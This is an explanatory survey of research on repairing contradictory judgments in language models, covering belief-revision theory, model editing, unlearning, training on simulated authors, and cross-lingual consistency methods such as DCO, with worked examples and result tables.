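Whether a repair is systematic is separate from whether it is small. Training that always kept the less confident of two contradictory judgments would be systematic, but it would give up more confidence than necessary. If both judgments were equally confident, choosing one at random would give up as little confidence as possible without being systematic.

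Counting flips isn't enough to measure the size of a repair. Changing either answer about Lisbon removes the contradiction, and either change counts as one flip. All 800 repairs in the invented example are minimal by this measure, including the 180 that reversed the more confident judgment.

Weighting the flips can separate them. One choice of weight is the confidence lost in a flip, measured as the distance of the original log-odds from 0. If every pair started with the Lisbon values, flipping the hesitant side would have a weight of 0.85 and flipping the confident side 2.94. The 800 repairs would then total 620 × 0.85 + 180 × 2.94, or about 1,056. Flipping the hesitant side every time would have totaled 680, so the actual repair would be 55% larger than necessary.

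The idea of a minimal repair predates language models. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the dominant theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. AGM represents beliefs as a set of sentences and describes how the set should change when a sentence is added or removed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), a central requirement is that people should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

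The original theory doesn't fit a model that contradicts itself well, because it assumes that a set of beliefs contains everything that follows from them. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent set would contain every sentence and wouldn't show which beliefs had conflicted. Later work avoids this problem by using belief bases, which list only the beliefs held independently. The closest counterpart to consistency training is consolidation, which makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing its more dispensable members.

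Counting also doesn't determine which of the three conflicting answers about sparrows, birds and feet to revise. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in explanation and inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature would generally rank above single facts, which favours keeping the general statement that birds have feet. Solvers that compute a minimal repair need a similar ranking or set of weights.

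Log-odds are only a rough substitute for entrenchment. A model may assign higher log-odds to a trivial fact than to a general principle that supports many other judgments, and a repair that is small in log-odds could then discard the principle.

When several ways of restoring consistency are equally good, the standard AGM method keeps only the beliefs they have in common. It would therefore drop both of two equally entrenched contradictory beliefs and leave the question open. By contrast, a loss that rewards certainty pushes the model towards one answer.

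### Changes to other judgments

The basic AGM rules don't protect unrelated beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could satisfy the rules by discarding every previous belief whenever new information contradicted one of them. Fine-tuning could also change unrelated beliefs, so a before-and-after comparison should include questions outside the contradictory pairs.

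Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, developed measures that are still suitable for checking what an update changed. If an update makes a model accept that a viper is a vertebrate, the model should also accept paraphrases of that claim and claims that follow from it, such as that a viper has a brain. Its answers should stay the same on similar but logically independent claims, such as that a viper is venomous, and on random ones, such as that Chile is a country. Hase and colleagues measured how often models met each of these conditions and how much their accuracy on other questions changed.

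They tested models with roughly 100 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. On facts about people, their editing method produced the intended answer 88% of the time. But only 48% of answers to unrelated questions about the same person stayed the same, compared with 64% of answers to random questions. After ten successive edits, only 7% of the answers about the same person stayed the same. Testing only random questions would have understated the unintended changes.

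Incorrect answers were also less stable. In a set of true/false claims, about 4% of the wrong answers changed after an unrelated edit, compared with 2.5% of the right ones. When Hase and colleagues reversed each claim in turn and recorded which others changed, the connections between claims looked "essentially random". They acknowledged that counting changed answers misses shifts in probability too small to reverse an answer. Recording the log-odds of the other judgments would capture those shifts.

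Few flips can also mean that a model changed too little. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, tested this in an artificial world where they could calculate the correct response. They generated sentences in which one fact made another more likely, so that where a person studied, for example, affected their probable occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on the sentences from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, then gave both models a new fact and compared the results.

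The language model learned the new fact 100% of the time, but when that fact should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the correct new answer only 1% of the time. Its accuracy on questions about other people barely changed. The edits replaced an old belief without updating what depended on it, so a repair of this kind could remove one contradiction and create another. Judged only by how many answers flipped, the edits would still look excellent, because they changed one answer and almost nothing else. The model was very small, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger one might do better.

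Later work, including the GPT-J edits described earlier, confirms that both missed and unnecessary changes are worth measuring. *DeltaLogic* (2026) separates the two by changing a premise in the prompt, without any training. Qwen3-0.6B appeared stable only because it abstained on every revised problem. A flip table for a model that can abstain therefore needs another row for abstentions, since a switch to abstaining could otherwise be mistaken for a successful repair.

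Researchers can also test how stable a model's new judgment is. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained on false facts still maintained them after two rebuttals in 47–55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The same test would show whether a judgment that flipped during consistency training flips back when challenged.

### Whether there is a belief to revise

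The 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues raises the possibility that a language model has no single set of beliefs to revise. It might instead simulate the many people who wrote its training text, or store their statements like a database. Two contradictory answers would then be like statements by two different people, and it would be unclear whose belief fine-tuning had changed.

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. It makes no sense to ask which food the book really prefers. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* (2026) reports that Anthropic found separate mechanisms in Claude for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Training could change one mechanism without changing the other.

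*Represented but misread* shows a related gap between a model's answers and its internal information. The base version of OLMo 2 answered "False" to almost every negated statement. Yet probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers but left the probes' performance unchanged. A flipped answer may therefore mean the model has started to use information it already had.

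Consistent answers don't guarantee a stable internal state either. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a secret number and answer yes/no questions about it. After each turn, they asked for the number in a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-4o's number changed on 43% of turns, although its answers in the main conversation never contradicted each other. This is weaker evidence about factual judgments, because the model had nowhere to record the number, whereas its parameters store facts about geography.

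The flip table doesn't depend on settling the question, because it records answers to stated questions, not beliefs. But the objection limits what a flip can show. If a new answer appears only under the trained wording, there is little reason to say the model has changed its mind about Lisbon. If it appears under many new wordings and in related questions, it is more reasonable to say so.

Whether a model ought to be consistent is a separate question, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the model's training. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a purely pretrained model serve to predict text. Since that text contains contradictions, a model that reproduces them is working as it should. Fine-tuning for truthfulness changes the standard, because the world contains no contradictions and a model meant to describe it correctly should avoid them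 too.

The argument for credences relies on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Credences of 0.95 and 0.30 in the same claim about Lisbon score 0.49 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. Replacing both with their average, 0.625, makes them consistent and lowers the score in both cases, to 0.28 and 0.78.

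This argument supports agreement only on a shared credence between about 0.504 and 0.704, because only those values score better than the original pair in both cases. All four losses in the earlier calculation ended outside that range, at 0.87, 0.74, nearly 1 and 0.30, so each makes the score worse if it favoured the wrong answer.

Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish a model's state from the process that produced it. They don't regard fine-tuning as the model rationally responding to evidence, because it changes the model from outside. The consistency requirement applies to the result, however it came about. On this view, a model can't be faulted for keeping the wrong side of a contradiction or for changing more than necessary during training. Those choices belong to the people who design the loss, who have practical reasons to prefer a small repair, since every unnecessary flip may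 replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

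## Models trained on simulated authors: frequency in the training text

To test whether fine-tuning is less likely to revise an answer that was common in the pretraining text, researchers need to know how often that text supported each side of the contradiction. Most developers don't publish the text. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided this problem by generating the whole corpus. They simulated 120 groups of authors with known opinions and trained a small model from scratch on each group's texts. They then trained each model further on text it had generated itself, and measured how many contradictions remained. The study predates ChatGPT, and its models learned only an artificial language.

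### An artificial language of orderings

The language has 200 names and two relations, R and S. Every sentence consists of a name, a relation and another name. Betz and Richardson suggest thinking of the names as tennis players, with R meaning "is taller than" and S meaning "is shorter than". The usual logic of height applies. For example, if Ana is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cleo, then Ana is taller than Cleo.

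Each simulated author ranked some of the players by height and had no opinion about the others. An author's beliefs were the comparisons that followed from this ranking, so no author's beliefs contradicted each other. The groups had 5, 15 or 25 authors. Authors in a group agreed in advance on the order of some share of the players, from none to three quarters. In half of the groups, authors could write down any comparison they believed. In the other half, they could only compare players fewer than 50 places apart in their own ranking, so readers had to infer the rest.

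The simulated authors wrote only what they believed, and their texts contained simple arguments, such as two comparisons followed by a third that they imply. Each group produced 101,000 texts. The models used T5, a Google design that can fill gaps in a text as well as continue it. To measure a model's credence in "Ana is taller than Bea", the researchers hid "is taller than" and recorded the probability the model gave to those words.

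### How consistent authors produce contradictory votes

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, so Betz and Richardson expected the model's credence in a sentence to match the sentence's vote ratio. This is the share of authors who accept the sentence, counting each author who expresses no view as half a vote. Voting on one sentence at a time can produce a contradiction even when each author's opinions are consistent. Suppose author 1 ranks three players from tallest to shortest as Ana, Bea, Cleo, author 2 ranks them Bea, Cleo, Ana, and author 3 ranks them Cleo, Ana, Bea. Two of the three authors then accept that Ana is taller than Bea, two accept that Bea is taller than Cleo, and two accept that Cleo is taller than Ana, which can't all be true.

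| Sentence | Author 1 | Author 2 | Author 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is taller than Bea | true | false | true | 2 of 3 |
| Bea is taller than Cleo | true | true | false | 2 of 3 |
| Cleo is taller than Ana | false | true | true | 2 of 3 |

Each sentence has majority support, but the three can't all be true. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), the idea grew out of research on courts. A majority of judges may find that a contract was valid, and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, while only a minority accept both and hold the defendant liable.

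A discursive dilemma requires a conflict among at least three sentences, so it could explain the contradictory answers about sparrows, birds and feet, but not those about the Lisbon pair. An author who understands both Lisbon wordings votes the same way on both, so the majority does too. Contradictions between paraphrases need another explanation, such as different authors using different wordings.

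The vote ratios in the table are also coherent as probabilities. Someone who thought the three rankings equally likely should have a credence of 2/3 in each sentence. The contradiction appears only when each credence becomes a yes/no judgment.

Betz and Richardson used a stricter test than probability theory or yes/no judgments require. For three sentences that can't all be true, they counted a violation if the two lowest credences added up to more than 1. The table's vote ratios fail this test because 2/3 + 2/3 exceeds 1 by 1/3. Credences of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 also fail, although a model with those credences would reject the first sentence and so avoid a contradiction. Three yes answers always fail, so the violation rate is an upper limit on the rate of contradictory judgments.

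### How closely the models followed the votes

The models' credences were close to the vote ratios for sentences on which more than two thirds of the authors expressed a view. The mean squared difference for these sentences was between 0.010 and 0.024, depending on the type of group, or a typical gap of 0.10 to 0.15. The match was closest in groups whose authors compared only nearby players. These authors had fewer different sentences to write, so each one appeared about twice as often. Betz and Richardson suggest that this may explain the closer match.

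The match failed for sentences that few or no authors expressed. If no author expresses a view, the vote ratio is 0.5 by definition, but the typical gap between that ratio and the model's credence was 0.34 to 0.44. A gap of 0.44 means a credence of about 0.94 or 0.06, so the models were often confident about comparisons that never appeared in their training text. Some of that confidence may be justified, because authors who compared only nearby players left out many true comparisons that followed from what they wrote. However, the gap was 0.42 even in groups of five authors who could write everything they believed, where a missing comparison meant that no author had an opinion. A model might have learned, for example, that certain names usually belong to taller players and applied this to new pairs. High confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that an answer was frequent in pretraining.

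Some models violated as many as one in five of the tested constraints. Groups whose votes contained more violations tended to produce models with more violations, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models' contradictions came from voting on one sentence at a time, "for lack of an alternative explanation". But that correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models. The credences that didn't come from any author's vote could plausibly explain some of the rest.

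### Training on self-written consequences

The second stage gave each model 600 steps of self-training. At each step, the researchers built 200 prompts from sentences in which the model had high credence, and the model wrote five continuations of each prompt. A filter kept the continuations that the model scored as most probable, provided they had at least six well-formed sentences. The researchers then hid the relation in each sentence and trained the model to restore it. The loss didn't reward consistency, so this isn't consistency training in the strict sense, and any improvement had to come from the arguments in the generated text.

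Violations fell substantially, for example from about 15% to under 4% in groups of 15 authors who had relatively diverse opinions and compared only nearby players. Betz and Richardson also trained control models on texts from the original corpus instead of the models' own. Contradictions did not fall comparably in these control models, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result. Repeating the authors' texts presumably reinforced the same conflicting votes.

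A model could also pass the test by becoming undecided and giving everything a credence of 0.5. This may explain part of the early improvement, because models that started out overconfident quickly became much less confident. But as training continued, confidence rose, in some cases above that of the authors' combined votes, while contradictions kept falling.

The models' credences moved away from their starting values quickly at first and then levelled off. Models that started with fewer contradictions moved less, as one would expect if the size of a repair depended on the size of the problem. But the measure combines all changes in credence, without separating necessary changes from collateral ones or comparing the total with the smallest change that would have worked.

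### Why a disbelieved consequence changes most

Suppose a model has credences of 0.95 in "Ana is taller than Bea", 0.90 in "Bea is taller than Cleo" and 0.60 in "Cleo is taller than Ana". If it starts a text with the first two sentences, it may go on to write that Ana is taller than Cleo, although its credence in that is only 0.40. Under cross-entropy, the upward push on each sentence's log-odds is 1 minus its credence, which is 0.05 and 0.10 for the two premises but 0.60 for the conclusion. The lower the model's credence in a sentence, the more training on the text raises that sentence's log-odds. Betz and Richardson found that the models occasionally wrote sentences in which they had low credence, and that these credences rose considerably during self-training.

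The same rule can work against a confident judgment. If the text starts with "Bea is taller than Cleo" and "Cleo is taller than Ana", the conclusion is that Bea is taller than Ana, which has a credence of 0.05. The push on that conclusion is 0.95, stronger than any push in the first text. The outcome therefore depends on which premises the model uses most often.

If the model wrote texts from all three pairs of premises equally often, each original sentence would be a premise in two thirds of the texts, and the other third would contain its negation. Cross-entropy would then move all three credences towards 2/3, and the contradiction would remain. The model would come to reject "Cleo is taller than Ana" only if more than half of the texts started with the other two sentences. Drawing the prompts from strong beliefs makes this more likely. In this calculation, confidence protects a judgment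 because of how the training text is selected, but the loss itself pushes hardest against confident judgments when a text contains their negation.

This would be a minimal repair by the log-odds measure, since it flips the sentence closest to 0.5, but it is unknown whether this happened in the experiment. Betz and Richardson cite their appendix for the course of violations over time, the structure of the generated texts and the models' distance from their starting credences, but they don't report a count of which sentence in an inconsistent triple was revised. The study therefore can't show whether the sentence with the fewest votes was usually the one revised, or whether a repair was arbitrary, although each model's four self-training runs could have been compared triple by triple. It also can't show whether the sentences that were kept were true, because the simulated players have no real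 heights.

### One new sentence against a shared belief

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), by the same researchers, came closer to testing a particular judgment. They trained 60 new models on the texts of groups of 15 authors. After the models had gone through a period of self-training, the researchers introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. In the main version, a fifth of the prompts for self-written text contained the new sentence.

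The models eventually accepted the new sentence fully. Unanimity in the pretraining text slowed the change but didn't prevent it. The change was also slower when the old belief was more entrenched, which Betz and Richardson measured by how far apart the two players were in the shared ranking. Swapping players several places apart contradicts many other shared comparisons, unlike swapping neighbours, which contradicts none. But deep entrenchment is possible only where the authors share many beliefs, and models trained on text from such groups started with a lower credence in the new sentence. Either the entrenchment or the lower starting credence could therefore explain the delay.

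Self-training also affected the other judgments. Models trained only on the new sentence accepted it, but their credences became much less consistent. When they trained on both the sentence and a record of their earlier beliefs, the violation measures more than quadrupled. Generating new text allowed a model to infer what else had to change. Even so, Betz and Richardson found that patterns of adjustment differed greatly between runs with the same model and similarly entrenched beliefs. The effect of a repair could therefore be predictable for the target sentence but much less so for related ones.

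### Frequency in larger models and real text

Later studies leave little doubt that frequency helps determine what a model answers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models were more likely to recall frequent facts in every language tested, and that this pattern appeared early in pretraining. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) adds causal evidence. Its experiment trained copies of one model on extra text that differed only in how often it linked each of two candidates with an institution. The more one-sided the text, the more the model's preference shifted towards the candidate linked more often.

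Frequency isn't the only influence, however. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) used corpora in which each problem appeared once with a correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would score 0.5. In a control with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the score fell from 5 points above that level to 7 points below when the errors followed a pattern the model could learn. An answer that fits a general pattern may therefore have an advantage beyond its frequency.

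These results show how a model comes to prefer an answer, but not whether frequency makes that answer harder to change later. The most direct evidence on that question comes from unlearning, which fine-tunes a model to stop producing particular information. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about either the frequent or the rare group.

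In the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model completed biographies, a format that the unlearning stage hadn't used, accuracy remained about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group. Larger models showed the same pattern. Unlearning had therefore created a new kind of contradiction, in which a model gave the wrong employer when answering a question but the right one when completing a biography, and this happened more often for frequent facts. The extra copies also used different sentence templates, so the benefit may have come partly from varied wording as well as repetition.

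Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, whose pretraining corpus is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones and were consistently harder to unlearn. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent answer, it still scored at least 99% when asked whether that answer was true or false. The saturation described earlier may contribute to this resistance. Under gradient ascent, one of the methods they used, a yes/no answer with a credence of 0.99 at first moves ten times more slowly than one with a credence of 0.90. They didn't compare frequent and rare facts with equal credences, so frequency may have no effect beyond the confidence it produces.

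Unlearning also differs from repairing a contradiction because it tries to remove one answer without training a competing one. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, supplied a competing answer, but in the prompt instead of through fine-tuning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, with a record of where each person, place or thing was mentioned. They then gave it false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" and asked it to complete the same sentence. The model was less likely to adopt the false answer if the subject and the original answer had often appeared together in training. It was more likely to adopt it if its own answer had switched between right and wrong during pretraining. Such instability might therefore help predict which side of a contradiction fine-tuning will revise.

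Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is more mixed. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined whether facts edited into models survived later fine-tuning on something else. Edits to common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to survive, while edits to rare words, such as "Lecanorales", tended to disappear. When an edit disappeared, the model often switched to a more common word of the same kind instead of returning to its original answer. This was a qualitative comparison of examples, and it concerned the frequency of words, not of facts, but it suggests that fine-tuning can favour a familiar answer that was on neither side of the original conflict.

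*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found no such effect. The experiment fine-tuned a model on the identifiers of terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. Of 43 terms the model had known beforehand, it got 24 wrong afterwards. A term's popularity in the corpus didn't significantly predict which terms it lost, though a sample of 43 could easily miss a moderate effect. Including a term in the fine-tuning data had a far larger effect, reducing its risk of being lost by 90%.

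*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models whose exposure to certain rules before reinforcement learning varied over three orders of magnitude. Rules with more exposure were less resistant to contrary evidence, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model already produces at least occasionally, so pretraining may make both a rule and the ability to abandon it common.

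## The same question in two languages

Most models' pretraining text contains far more English than any other language, so how often a fact appears in it depends on the language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* tested OLMo-7B, a mostly English model, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that the model recalled it. The model's accuracy reached about 80% in English, well above its accuracy in most other languages. Such a model could correctly answer in English that Lisbon is farther west than Dublin and give the opposite answer in Swahili.

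Models' answers conflict more often between dissimilar languages. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, replaced only the subject of English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" with its name in another language. The models' predictions changed more when that language was less similar to English, and a difference in script mattered most in two of the three types of model.

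*Optimizing Language Models for Crosslingual Knowledge Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces direct consistency optimization (DCO) to remove such conflicts. DCO trains the answers in both languages without requiring labels for which is correct. Its optimum has an exact formula, so we can calculate which answer the model should give after training.

### The loss and its optimum

Let ρ be the original model and π the model in training. Let x be the English question and y an answer to it, with x′ and y′ as their Swahili translations. For English, the objective to minimize is

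KL(π(· | x) ‖ ρ(· | x)) − β₁ E[log ρ(y′ | x′)], with y drawn from π(· | x).

The first term keeps the model's English answers close to its original ones. The second rewards English answers whose Swahili translations had high probability under the original model. β₁ sets how strongly Swahili influences the English answers, so a small β₁ limits how much they change. The Swahili objective has the same form, with the languages swapped and a strength of β₂.

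The minimum is a weighted product of the original model's two answer distributions:

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · ρ(y′ | x′)^β₁

π*(y′ | x′) ∝ ρ(y′ | x′) · ρ(y | x)^β₂.

Optimizing this objective directly requires the model to generate many answers during training. DCO avoids this by using a fixed set of questions with candidate answers in both languages. For each question, it picks two candidates without marking either as better, then trains the model to change their relative probability by the right amount. For a yes/no question with original log-odds a in English and b in Swahili, the loss is

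|a_new − a − β₁b| + |b_new − b − β₂a|.

The loss reaches zero when a_new = a + β₁b and b_new = b + β₂a. Both targets come from the original model and stay fixed. In the earlier calculation with separate parameters, an answer could lose because it moved faster than the other. Here, speed affects only how long training takes, provided training reaches the minimum.

Suppose the model's credence in "yes" is 0.95 in English and 0.30 in Swahili, which correspond to log-odds of 2.94 and −0.85. The table shows the optimum for several choices of strengths.

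| β₁ (English) | β₂ (Swahili) | Final credence, English | Final credence, Swahili | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Both yes |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.39 | 0.47 | Both no |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.94 | 0.47 | Still contradictory |
| 4 | 4 | 0.39 | over 0.99 | Both flip, still contradictory |

At equal strengths, the model keeps the English answer because it was more confident in that one. The final log-odds are 2.10, the sum of the original ones, whereas the squared log-odds loss gave their average. DCO can therefore make a model more confident even when its answers already agree. For example, two credences of 0.80 both become 0.94.

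With strengths of 4 and 1/4, the less confident Swahili answer survives. In English, Swahili's log-odds count four times as much as normal, so they outweigh the English log-odds. The reversal happens once β₁ exceeds 2.94/0.85, or about 3.5. Confidence determines which answer survives only if the designer gives both languages similar weight.

The last two rows show why the strengths must multiply to 1. If β₂ = 1/β₁, the final Swahili log-odds are b + a/β₁. Multiplying this by β₁ gives β₁b + a, the final English log-odds, so the two always have the same sign and the answers agree. With any other product, some starting credences will lead to a contradiction. For example, the answers can still disagree because neither flips when both strengths are too low, or because both flip when both strengths are too high.

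The condition guarantees the same ranking of answers but not the same probabilities. Liu and colleagues chose this weaker definition because probabilities can differ across languages for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Gemma 3 12B gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" but only 0.13 after the German equivalent.

The formula extends to more languages, and at equal strengths each language's final log-odds are the sum of all the original ones. Four languages at 0.30 would then pull an English credence of 0.95 below 0.5, much as extra paraphrases can under the log-odds loss. With any one of those languages alone, the English credence would stay above 0.5.

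### Results in nine models

Liu and colleagues tested DCO on nine open-weight models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three question sets covering 26 languages in total. They measured consistency with RankC, which compares how a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages and gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. The score is not the percentage of matching answers, and two random rankings of four options would average about 38 out of 100.

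One experiment trained five of the models jointly in 12 languages on MMMLU, a translated set of general-knowledge questions. It compared DCO with three other methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates the correct answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the correct answer to a randomly chosen wrong one.
- CALM takes a majority vote among the model's answers in different languages and trains the model to prefer the winner.

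SFT and DPO need correct answers, while CALM and DCO don't. The table gives the average change across the five models, in points.

| Method | Consistency | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +1.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| DPO | +6.6 | +4.6 | +6.6 |
| CALM | +2.4 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| DCO | +6.9 | +2.7 | +4.3 |
| DPO, then DCO | +8.9 | +4.3 | +6.4 |

DCO made the models about as consistent as DPO did without using correct answers, but it improved accuracy less. CALM reduced accuracy on average. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unreliable votes from languages in which the models perform poorly, although they had left the two weakest, Swahili and Yoruba, out of this experiment. CALM's vote also counts a guess as much as a confident answer, whereas DCO's product gives the guess little weight.

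Weighting by confidence helps if confident answers are more often right. Liu and colleagues checked this in Qwen2.5-14B using entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1.39 when it spreads it evenly over four. Average entropy was 0.41 for questions the model answered correctly and 0.98 for those it got wrong. They calculated that the exact optimum would score 77.0% on MMMLU, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English, its best language.

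They also trained the models on English and one other language at a time. In the largest model of each series, consistency rose by 5 to 13 points on MMMLU, 5 to 9 on commonsense questions and 12 to 17 on factual associations such as which country Berlin is the capital of. English accuracy changed by −2.5 to +1.6 points on MMMLU and the commonsense questions, and rose by 1 to 8 on the factual associations. The other languages' average accuracy rose in every case, by up to 18 points.

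These gains didn't require English. Training Qwen2.5-14B on factual associations in Korean and French raised its accuracy from 41% to 52% in Korean and from 37% to 54% in French. Training the same model on 390 high-school microeconomics questions also raised its consistency on other subjects, by about 11 points on anatomy, medical genetics and mathematics.

### Protecting one language

Liu and colleagues then varied the strengths for English paired with Swahili and with Yoruba, the two languages with the lowest accuracy on MMMLU. In the "English protected" setting, the strength is 0.1 for English and 10 for the other language. They swapped these values to protect the other language.

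| Pair and setting | Consistency | English accuracy | Other language's accuracy | English answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, before training | 49.4 | | | |
| Equal strengths | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 | over 18.7% |
| English protected | 56.6 | slightly up | +4.2 | 18.7% |
| Swahili protected | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 | 34.0% |
| Yoruba, before training | 45.7 | | | |
| Equal strengths | 57.2 | −15.9 | −1.2 | 38.7% |
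| English protected | 51.7 | +3.0 | +1.4 | 19.0% |
| Yoruba protected | 55.4 | −20.0 | −1.2 | 42.5% |

Consistency rose in all six cases, but the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the strengths. Protecting Yoruba raised consistency by 10 points, but English accuracy fell by 20 points and Yoruba accuracy didn't improve. Even equal strengths were harmful for this pair. Either the model's errors in Yoruba must sometimes have been confident enough to override English, or training must have moved the model away from the calculated optimum.

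The strengths affected how often each side changed. When protection shifted from English to Swahili, the share of answers that changed rose from 18.7% to 34.0% in English and fell from 54.2% to 44.8% in Swahili. Even then, Swahili answers changed more often than English ones.

The formula alone doesn't explain this. With a strength of 0.1, an answer should flip only if the other language's log-odds have the opposite sign and are more than ten times as large. This could happen often in Swahili if the model was nearly undecided, but it less plausibly explains the changes in a fifth of the English answers. Shared parameters and training noise may account for many of these changes. Liu and colleagues don't report a control run that would settle this.

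They recommend protecting the language with better answers, which may not be English, and using equal strengths when the two are about equally good. The method doesn't otherwise use correctness, so a designer has to know which language is more reliable before choosing the strengths, or test several choices on questions with known answers.

### PolyFact and the limits of transfer

Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) gave DCO a harder test in an independent comparison, *PolyFact*. They built a set of almost 60,000 multiple-choice questions, each in 12 languages, about facts from Wikidata, a public database. They trained OLMo-2-7B, a mostly English model, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which had more multilingual pretraining.

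The paper compares DCO with SFT, CM-Align and a version of GRPO. CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as the standard for other languages, so the choice to keep the English side is made in advance. The version of GRPO rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus if all 12 answers are correct. Under both SFT and GRPO, the known correct answer therefore determines which side should be kept.

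The table separates facts that a model answered correctly in all 12 languages from those it answered consistently but wrongly. The last column gives accuracy in the training languages on KLAR, a test in which the model writes the answer instead of choosing from a list. Rows below each baseline show changes in percentage points.

| Model and method | Right in all languages | Consistently wrong | Accuracy on written answers |
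|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before training | 1.7% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| SFT | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| DCO | +4.7 | +2.6 | +6.3 |
| CM-Align | +2.6 | +0.1 | +11.8 |
| GRPO | +0.2 | −0.1 | +8.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, before training | 5.3% | 1.7% | 47.7% |
| SFT | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 | +0.2 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 |

DCO produced the largest gains in consistency on both models, but some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. Wrong answers accounted for 2.6 of the 7.3 points gained in OLMo-2, or more than a third, and about a sixth of the gain in Qwen-2.5. No other method increased the share of consistently wrong facts by more than 0.2 points.

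The gains also depended on the type of question. DCO raised RankC by 5.9 points on PolyFact in both models, but by no more than 0.5 on two other multiple-choice sets. When the models had to write their own answers, DCO helped OLMo-2 but not Qwen-2.5, whose accuracy fell from 53% to 45% in Russian and from 25% to 15% in Korean. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mainly shifts probability among answers the model can already choose from, which helps little when the question lists no options. The microeconomics experiment kept the same question format, which may be why its gains transferred more easily.

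Some conflicts between languages may arise because a model fails to produce a fact in one language, rather than because its knowledge differs between them. When von Rad and colleagues examined the layers of OLMo 2 during a Spanish question, "London" ranked highly but the Spanish form, "Londres", did not. The model seemed to have retrieved the fact but failed to produce it in Spanish. If so, correcting the Spanish answer would improve the model's access to a fact it already had, as with OLMo 2's negated statements.

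### Whether the weaker language moves

In the joint experiment, DCO improved accuracy by 4.3 points in other languages and 2.7 in English. These gains show only the net change in right answers, so they don't establish that answers in other languages moved towards English. When Liu and colleagues protected English from Swahili, 54.2% of the Swahili answers changed, but accuracy rose by only 4.2 points. If both figures cover the same questions, up to 25% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong while 29% went from wrong to right. Or no right answers may have been lost, and most of the changes may have been from one wrong answer to another.

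Neither study gives a full count of answers that were right before training and wrong after, but a fall in accuracy gives a minimum. English accuracy fell by 15.9 points when English and Yoruba were trained together at equal strengths, so at least 15.9% of the English answers must have gone from right to wrong. Since 38.7% changed in total, at most 27.3% can have gone from right to wrong. In PolyFact, DCO lowered OLMo-2's English accuracy from 75.6% to 71.9%, so the model lost at least 77 correct answers out of 2,039. Swahili accuracy rose from 34.1% to 39.2% in the same run.

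Von Rad and colleagues describe some of the regressions, but only for GRPO, and they don't give the total number. Questions with proper nouns as answers made up 55% of the test but 61% of the regressions in Russian, 73% in Spanish and 76% in French. Often the model gave the correct answer, but in English.

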